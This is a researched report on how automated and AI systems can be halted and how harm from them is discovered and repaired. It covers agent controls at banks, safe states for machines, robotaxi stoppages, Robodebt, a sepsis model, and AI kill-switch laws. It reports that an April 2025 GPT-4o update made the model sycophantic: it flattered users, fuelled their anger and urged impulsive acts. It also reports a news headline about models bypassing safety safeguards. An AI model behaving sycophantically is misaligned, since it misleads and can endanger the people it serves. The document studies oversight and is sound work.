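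While Bank of America works out who is liable for payments made by an AI agent, it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. This would catch many mistakes before they became final, but approvers can miss them, as three did when they approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders.

Several banks reviewed their AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report of 23 November 2026, republished by Business Standard as *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The banks are limiting how long agents can work, how much they can do and which systems they can reach. They are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started, and testing backups for work such as fraud detection. No bank had suffered such an incident itself.

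According to one source, banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved its actions, which would also help them recall its payments.

How much an operator can recover depends on the type of transaction and how far it has got:

| Transaction | Method | Time window | Who decides | What stays unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share order, not yet executed | Cancel the order | Until the exchange matches it, often under a second | The firm that placed it | Nothing |
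| US share trade in regular hours, within the price bands | Sell the shares again | No deadline, but the price keeps moving | The firm | Any fall in price, plus trading costs |
| US share trade outside regular hours | Clearly erroneous review | Usually 30 minutes to file, with a decision by the next morning's opening | An exchange or FINRA official | Any loss below the threshold |
| US wire transfer, not yet accepted | Cancel the order | Until the bank accepts it | The sender | Nothing, apart from fees |
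| US wire transfer, accepted by the recipient's bank | Cancellation by agreement, or a lawsuit | Days if the recipient cooperates, possibly years in court | The recipient's bank, then a court | Money the recipient may keep or has spent, and legal costs |
| EU instant payment | Ask for the money back, or sue | The payment arrives within 10 seconds, so only afterwards | The recipient or a court | Whatever the recipient doesn't return |
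| US credit card payment | Dispute the charge | 60 days from the statement for billing errors | The card issuer, under the law and network rules | Purchases the shop delivered as ordered |
| Blockchain payment | Voluntary return or, very rarely, a fork | 33 days in the case of The DAO | The recipient, or most of the network | Usually everything |

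## Physical systems that are not safe when stopped

Halting an agent that controls a machine can cause new harm, whereas halting one that trades shares or pays bills at least prevents further trades and payments. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come to a halt "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, such rules seldom specify what counts as one.

A circular saw has an obvious safe state, because without power the blade slows to a stop and is then harmless. Some other machines don't become safe just by being switched off, because other processes continue. Chemicals keep reacting, gravity pulls down a drone whose rotors have stopped, and traffic keeps arriving behind a car that has halted in its lane. The safe state can also depend on location, since the same stationary car would be harmless in a car park.

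### Three ways to halt a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in when the moving parts lose power.

| Category | What happens | Example | Why it suits the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | A conveyor belt carrying boxes | Friction stops the belt quickly and nothing falls |
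| 1 | The controller brings the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | A robot arm swinging a heavy part | The motors can brake the arm along its planned path, and mechanical brakes then hold it |
| 2 | The controller brings the machine to a halt and the power stays on | A machine tool whose motor holds the cutting head at an exact height | The tool can resume without losing its position |

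For an emergency stop, the standard permits only category 0, which cuts the power immediately, and category 1, which cuts it after a controlled stop. Both cut the power because a machine that keeps it may start moving again if its controller is faulty. The rule works well for machines that are safe without power, but a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load in a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop is safe if the crane lowers the load to the ground before the power goes off, but this takes longer and needs a working controller.

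### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Many industrial reactions give off heat, which the plant has to remove even after it stops adding ingredients. To shut down such a reactor, operators therefore close the feed first, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has finished, then release the pressure and finally switch off the pumps. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown, in contrast to the simple stop of an escalator.

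Suppose a vessel holds 5 tonnes of liquid, the reaction inside releases 100 kilowatts of heat, and somebody switches off the cooling along with everything else. Warming the liquid by one degree Celsius takes about 10 megajoules, so the temperature at first rises by 0.6 degrees a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10-degree rise. If this one does, the first 10 degrees take 12 minutes, the next 10 take 6, the next 10 take 3, and so on until the ingredients run out.

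A badly sequenced shutdown contributed to one of Europe's worst chemical accidents. On Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at a plant near Seveso in Italy interrupted an unfinished batch because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating and the stirrer but did not cool the batch. The vessel's upper wall was still hot and warmed the surface of the unstirred liquid until a runaway reaction began. About seven hours after the interruption, the vessel released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, and the authorities evacuated more than 700 people.

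Nobody can switch a nuclear reactor off completely. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and continue to produce decay heat. A common approximation is

P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

P₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, t is the time in seconds since shutdown, and T is how many seconds the reactor had been running. The table applies the formula to a reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

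| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW |

These values may be off by about a quarter, but the scale is right. A day after shutdown, the remaining heat can still boil away more than 500 tonnes of water a day.

The three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The earthquake also cut off outside power, so the plant relied on backup generators to cool the reactors. A tsunami flooded most of these generators about 50 minutes later, and all three cores melted within days. Some newer reactors remove decay heat through gravity and evaporation, so they can stay cool for three days without outside power or operators.

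### Drones and legged robots

A drone that cuts its motors at 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later, at roughly 110 kilometres an hour if air resistance is ignored. Drones therefore need a programmed response to losing radio contact with the operator, called lost-link behaviour. Depending on its settings, a drone may hover and wait, fly back to its starting point or land where it is, which is sensible over a field but not over a motorway.

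A drone may not have enough battery left to fly home. From 2 kilometres away, a drone that flies at 10 metres per second needs 200 seconds to return in still air and 400 seconds against a wind of 5 metres per second. If the link fails when it has 300 seconds of battery left, it will get home in still air, but against that wind it will come down before it arrives.

Lost-link behaviour can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base, and it flew about 23 miles, entering the restricted airspace around Washington, before the operators regained control.

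Legged robots need power to stay upright. A humanoid robot might weigh 65 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If its joints go limp, it can collapse in about half a second, and if they lock, it may topple over in a second or two. The fall releases about 570 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 12 metres. In a category 1 stop, the robot instead kneels or sits down before the power goes off. But kneeling requires a working balance controller, and a fault in that controller may be the reason for the stop.

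ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they move on legs or wheels. In 2025 it was still a working draft and had yet to go through the committee draft and international ballot that precede publication. ISO projects commonly take about three years, so publication before 2028 would be fast. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, mostly concerns arms fixed to the floor. A factory can fence off the area where a humanoid might fall, but then people can't work beside it, and being able to work beside people is one of the main reasons to buy a humanoid.

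### The minimal risk condition

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that lowers a car's risk of crashing when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The term is more cautious than "safe state" because a stopped car may still be in other people's way. In a Level 3 car, which drives itself under limited conditions, the system first prompts the driver to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, has to reach the minimal risk condition without a driver.

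UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. If there is a severe fault, it may begin immediately. During the manoeuvre, the system switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s².

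The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour and now allows up to 130. At 130, the car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds and another 163 while braking, so it needs 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop. The system has to drive competently throughout, since nobody else is driving. Drivers in takeover studies take 2.72 seconds on average, well under the ten allowed, but the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed 25.7 seconds.

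### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. So it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles per hour, before stopping. She survived with severe injuries.

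Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not track them, so it began a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk without registering that someone was under the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV accused Cruise of initially showing officials only the video up to the car's first stop, which Cruise disputed. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A year later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that its report to the US road safety regulator had left out the dragging,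 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi service in December 2024.

A latching halt, which holds until a person resets it, would have prevented the second movement. But if every robotaxi latched wherever it stopped, a car that stopped in a fast lane with a minor fault would block it until someone arrived. Whether a car should stay put or move depends on what has just happened, which the Cruise car's software misidentified.

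### Robotaxis that stop in the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions across the city, and the company halted its service until the next day. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described more than 1,500 stalled Waymos in its account of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at just over 800, so the larger number probably counts stoppages, including repeat stalls by the same car.

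People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

The cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars treat such junctions as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car occasionally sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may go. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and cars waited in the road for answers.

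An invented example shows how this can stop most of a fleet. A fleet has 800 cars that each ask for help once an hour, and 20 remote workers who take 30 seconds per answer. The workers can give 40 answers a minute and need to give only about 13. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The workers can now keep only 40 × 5 = 200 cars moving. The other 600 are stationary, and each waits about 15 minutes for an answer. With twice as many workers, 400 cars would move. If the cars asked only every 20 minutes, the original 20 workers could keep nearly all of them moving.

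Waymo told the supervisors that it had adjusted its driving system and created a way to prioritise urgent problems, but it declined to say how many remote workers it has per car. Some regulators now set this ratio. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of language models, Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per car by default, and never fewer than one for every three cars. The 800 cars in the example would need at least 267 remote safety officers.

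Adding remote workers doesn't help if robotaxis can't contact them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. An earthquake could do the same over a larger area, when ambulances most need clear roads.

The largest known stoppage since then was in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, and involved Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Police counted more than 100 halted cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Carscoops puts the number at about 200 and reports several collisions but no injuries.

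HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news site, reports that a passenger's car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The emergency button did not help. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder, so it could evidently reach a safer place once it recovered from whatever had stopped it. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use a lane, 2,000 drivers have to notice and avoid a car stopped there for two hours.

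Reports disagree about the cause. NOWnews (2026), a Taiwanese site that relays reporting by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop on the spot so they could collect data. A commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place. The final report was due by the end of May. According to FintecDaily (2026), as of early September Baidu had still not publicly explained the failure, though it had resumed a limited service in Wuhan's outer districts.

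If the engineers' command was the cause, the fleet's stop function worked as intended and endangered the passengers. If the cars lost their connection, their fallback stopped them regardless of where they were. In either case, the cars did not first look for a suitable place to stop.

Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for driverless cars, according to unnamed sources cited in April by The Straits Times in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators had resumed issuing permits by July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. China has also issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Ifeng's commentary says the final draft required a car to rely on its own onboard systems when communication or remote assistance fails.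 Shanghai's rules also set a 15-minute deadline for sending staff to an immobilised car.

Smaller stoppages have continued in San Francisco. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes about a dozen Waymos stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July, some of which ran out of battery and had to be towed. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after its cars blocked flooded streets. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Making the cars stop more readily for water lowers the risk that a passenger drowns but raises the risk that a stopped car blocks an ambulance.

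### The fallback has to keep working

Stopping the main controller of such a system means handing control to a simpler one. A drone's autopilot takes over from its pilot, a thermostat from the software optimising a plant's cooling, and a basic braking program from the software driving a car. An order to halt everything would stop the simpler controller too. If an AI agent runs a plant's cooling, the operator should be able to revoke all of the agent's credentials without affecting the thermostat.

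The handover also has to work when the agent halts without warning. A common method is a watchdog timer, a small device or program that checks for a regular signal from the main controller. If the signal comes every second and the watchdog waits for three missed signals, the fallback takes over about three seconds after the agent halts, whatever the reason. An agent can keep sending the signal while giving harmful commands, which the watchdog doesn't detect, so the system also needs separate limits on temperature or pressure.

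A simpler controller can be harder to supervise. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a simpler mode without their usual protection against stalling. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilots were stalling the aircraft, and they did not correct the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

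Many fallbacks fail because they share a weakness with the main system or with each other. At Fukushima, one flood disabled most of the backup generators. The Cruise car planned its pull-over using its main software's misinterpretation of the crash. A robotaxi that needs the mobile network to ask for help shouldn't also need it to find a safe place to stop.

The main controller also has to keep the system in situations the fallback can handle. In a design that computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system as long as a simple, well-tested one could still rescue it, and the simple one takes over before that limit. The drone with five minutes of battery, facing a wind of 5 metres per second, can cover 300 × 5 = 1,500 metres on its way home, so it has to turn back before it is 1.5 kilometres away, and earlier still to leave power for landing. Similarly, a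 robotaxi might have to avoid roads without a shoulder unless it can reliably drive to the next exit after losing its connection.

Fallbacks also fail unnoticed, because they are idle most of the time. If a backup breaks at random once every ten years on average, and its owner discovers this only during tests, the share of time for which it is broken is roughly

failure rate × time between tests / 2

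With one test a year, the backup would be unavailable in about 5 percent of emergencies (0.1 × 1 / 2), or one in 20. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 percent, but a test of the real handover briefly puts the machine under the control of a backup that may be broken.

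## Harms discovered long after release

A robotaxi stalled at a junction draws complaints within minutes, but other automated systems have harmed people for years before anyone stopped them. This delayed-onset harm has two common causes, which call for different kinds of monitoring.

Some harm takes time to develop, so even a perfect monitor of harm would detect nothing at first. A person who talks to a chatbot every night may take months to become dependent on it, and a security flaw in AI-written code does no damage until an attacker finds it.

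Other harm happens immediately, but each case looks ordinary. If a computer error causes the government to send a man a letter demanding money he doesn't owe, he may assume that he made a mistake on a form. A thousand people with the same letter could work out what is wrong by comparing their cases, but they don't know one another. The evidence exists from the first day, and whoever holds all the records could find the fault by adding up the cases.

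### Exposure times delay

Suppose a system harms n people a day, the harm takes L days to appear, and somebody needs another W days to recognise the cases and halt the system. Then

people harmed = n × W + n × L

By the time of the stop, the harm has appeared in n × W people and has yet to appear in another n × L.

If n is 20 people a day, L is 90 days and W is 30 days, the system halts on day 120 with 600 people visibly harmed. Harm will appear in another 1,800 over the next 90 days. The count quadruples after the stop, which could look as if the stop had failed. Recognising the cases sooner could spare at most 600 people. To reduce the 1,800, the operator needs an earlier warning sign or a slower release.

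A slower release reduces the total harm even though staff take longer to notice the problem. If the operator starts with a tenth of the users, the system harms two people a day. If staff need to see 600 cases before they notice a pattern, they will take 300 days instead of 30, but the system will harm 780 people in total (600 before they notice and 180 after) instead of 2,400.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

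Even a harm that is detected quickly can affect many people if the system is widely used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

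OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If half of them used it during those five days, and the update seriously harmed one in 100,000 of that half, it harmed 2,500 people. Both shares are guesses, and nobody has measured the harm.

OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and the company had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it as a fault, so a company that relies on their ratings may mistake it for an improvement.

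Slower effects on mental health are harder to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some, so this isn't a count of people harmed. Estimating the harm would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

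In a four-week trial with 981 people, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more. The trial was also too short to detect harm that takes a year to develop.

### Why the newest systems look safest

Suppose 100,000 people start using a chatbot on the day of its release, and it harms 100 of them. Forty of these harms are reported in the first six months and the other 60 over the next year and a half. A later version with the same number of users and the same faults will also have 40 reports after six months, so it will look 60 percent safer than the older version, which by then has 100.

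The simplest correction is to compare the versions at the same age. The older one also had 40 reports after six months. An analyst can also estimate the eventual total by dividing the reports so far by the share that normally arrives by that age, here 40 / 0.4 = 100. Insurers do something similar when they set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet. Both corrections assume that reports about the new version arrive at the usual speed, which may be wrong if that version causes a new kind of harm.

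Frequent updates also make it hard to tell which version caused a harm. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or roughly one every ten weeks. A harm that took 90 days to appear would usually surface after users had moved to a later version, which might then get the blame. The provider may also believe that retiring the old version fixed the problem, although the later version could have the same fault.

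AI-written code can also look safer than it is, because recently merged flaws have had little time to cause a break-in. Veracode, which sells software for checking code, reported in 2025 that it had given more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks and that 45 percent of the results contained a security flaw. It had chosen tasks in which such flaws are possible, so the rate for all AI-written code is probably lower. A company's new code may contain more flaws than its old code yet have led to fewer break-ins, and halting the coding agent doesn't remove the flaws.

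### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian banking regulator's summary of the official inquiry, says that the scheme covered the period back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging". The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight.

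If a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and properly claims benefits for the other half, averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The software calculates that the government paid her too much, and she is asked to prove otherwise, possibly with payslips from five years earlier.

A single letter like this looks like a routine query. Even a Senate committee could not get a good estimate of how many were wrong, because the department denied that there were any errors, according to The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017). The department thought the system should work by asking people to respond to its assessments.

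By the end of 2016, however, the scheme was already under heavy public criticism. In June 2017 the committee called for its suspension (The New Daily, *Centrelink told to halt ‘robo-debt’ program*, 2017). The government rejected the committee's report (iTnews, *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program*) and kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

A later Senate report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. If the scheme had reached people at an even rate from September 2016, when its online system came into force, it would have added about 11,400 a month, and a halt in June 2017 would have spared roughly 330,000. The real rate varied, but most of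 the avoidable harm probably came after discovery, when the government chose not to stop the scheme.

Some people had challenged their debts before a tribunal, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions in welfare cases, so lawyers could not easily see a pattern. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the significant decisions. It also recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions so independent experts could check them, and consider giving some body the power to audit such systems. An auditor could test a sample of a few hundred debts without waiting for anyone to complain.

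### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to recognise early to treat well. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores patients by their risk of sepsis and alerts staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The probability that the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

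University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore got credit for predicting cases that doctors had already recognised. Its accuracy fell when the researchers excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

The model alerted staff to nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of them had sepsis. Correct alerts therefore covered at most 2.4 percent of all patients, or about a third of the 7 percent who developed sepsis. Individual doctors were unlikely to notice this because about one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, so a death without a prior alert looks like many other deaths.

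Epic released a revised model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 patient visits in four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site. But when the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

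Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, four years after the first study, while 95 used the better, revised one. Results also vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the original scored anywhere from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital can't know how well the model works there without running its own test.

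Nobody knows how many patients the original model harmed. Missing a case could have caused harm only if staff would have acted sooner with an alert, or relied on the absence of one.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Halt | Repair | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | November 2019 | Refunds agreed in 2020, compensation payments continuing into 2028 | About 433,000 |
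| Epic's first sepsis model | 2018 | June 2021, by outside researchers | No general halt | Revised model in 2022, which many hospitals had not adopted by August 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | Earlier version restored, no known repair for individual users | Possibly hundreds of millions exposed, number harmed unknown |

### How medicine looks for late harm

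Drug companies and regulators have long known that tests before release can't find every harm. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 out of ten million patients would suffer it. The same limit applies when an AI company tests a new model on 3,000 users.

Regulators continue to monitor products after approval, a practice called post-market surveillance. Much of it relies on doctors, patients and manufacturers reporting problems. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices, lists the weaknesses of these reports. People under-report problems, the information is often incomplete, and the reports don't show how many people used the product. Two hundred reports are alarming for a device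 with 10,000 users but may mean little for one with 10 million.

Reports of individual cases are especially poor at revealing harm that resembles a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller, and only comparing the two groups revealed the added risk.

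The review of device research also covers registries, which follow everyone who has received a device, and active monitoring, in which researchers search routine medical records for problems in near real time. These methods provide the missing count of users but are expensive to run. Few medical AI tools are monitored this closely. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of healthcare AI models approved by the US regulator included plans for surveillance after release. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, although changes in patients, equipment or medical practice can make them less accurate.

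*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses an extra difficulty in monitoring prediction tools. Doctors act on a tool's warnings, which changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are correct and doctors prevent the illness in 15 of those 40 patients. Only 25 warnings then appear correct in the records, so preventing illness makes the tool look less accurate.

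### Reaching people after the stop

Shutting down an AI system protects people who have not yet used it. To help those who already have, the operator first has to identify them. Hospitals use batch numbers and registries to trace patients who received a faulty implant. An AI provider could similarly record which version of a model each account used and on which dates. Some coding agents already add their name to the changes they make, which lets a company find and recheck them.

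Like the logs of a break-in, these records are useful only if the provider keeps them until somebody discovers the harm. Keeping every private conversation for years would create its own serious risk, but a list of accounts, versions and dates is far less sensitive and is enough to send a warning.

The warning has to give people information they can use. A hospital can call back patients with a faulty implant for a check-up. A message telling hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users that the model may have flattered them in April would be much less useful. OpenAI could instead search the affected conversations for dangerous ones, such as those where the model encouraged someone to stop taking medication, but that would mean examining very private material. OpenAI's account of the episode lists changes to testing and training and mentions no attempt to contact individual users.

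Recalling a faulty model is easy when the provider runs it on its own servers and hard when each customer has to switch, as with Epic's model. Withdrawal can also upset people who depend on a product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Doctors taper some drugs instead of stopping them suddenly, and a provider could similarly give users notice and point those in distress to human help.

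Robodebt shows how long compensation can take even when the operator has everyone's name and address. After a class action, the government agreed in November 2020 to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. New claims followed the Royal Commission's findings. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the agency notified eligible people in November 2025, and a court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. Most payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the halt.

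About 125,000 people will receive this money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, or an average of A$3,800 each. Administering the payments may cost up to A$60 million more, or A$480 a person. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, eight times the A$300 million it had hoped to recover in 2016–17. Payments cannot make up for some of the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

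## Legal deadlines compared with machine timescales

In June 2017 an Australian Senate committee recommended suspending Robodebt, but the recommendation was not binding, and the scheme continued for another 29 months. A law, by contrast, could specify how quickly a harmful AI system must be stopped, how soon the company must report the incident, and how long the system must stay off. So far, lawmakers have mostly set deadlines for reports.

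### How long a stop may take

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system (the "provider"), such as one used in hiring or policing, to make sure that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This covers only the stopping itself, and the Act sets no time limit for it. The wording doesn't rule out a button that takes an hour to work, though a court might.

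The Act relies on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to detect risks and decide how to respond. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk has to suspend its use, for which there is no deadline, and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". Perez points out that deployers monitor a system according to the provider's instructions, so they have little independent means of finding a risk that the provider missed. No authority can press the stop button itself, but a national authority that steps in can give the company up to 15 working days (three weeks) to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

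The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to require a provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

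Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop anything:

| Instrument | What triggers a stop | Who halts or orders the halt | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A risk, or a breach of the Act | The overseer, deployer or provider, or an authority that removes the system from the market | "Immediately" for a provider that finds a breach, up to 15 working days once an authority intervenes |
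| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee alters a system so that it can't label its output | The provider, by revoking the licence | 96 hours |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or a provider's breach of the rules | The provider or a regulator | "Promptly" for illegal content |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | A major security threat, or a provider's breach of the rules | The provider or a regulator | None given |
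| Korea's informatization act | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency, by a request that binds the company unless it has good cause to refuse | None given |
| Korea's AI act | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The science minister | None given |
| Vietnam's AI law | A serious incident | The developer, provider or a state agency | "Promptly" for developers and providers |

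Only two of these set a numeric time limit. California gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence over missing labels, not harm, and the system keeps running for everybody else. Some trading and machinery rules set limits of seconds or less, so numeric deadlines for stopping a system are possible in principle.

The ratio of seven to forty slightly understates how often the law requires a stop. Perez counts thirteen US state laws on companion chatbots separately, and none of them requires one. Counting them as one law would make the ratio seven to 28. He also includes company policies and international principles, which cannot be enforced as law. But only three of the seven, those of the EU and Vietnam and Korea's informatization act, deal with a system while it is operating. The others provide for suspending a service, revoking a licence or ordering a company to end a breach.

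### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to do four things:

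- stop inference, the running of the model to produce outputs
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down

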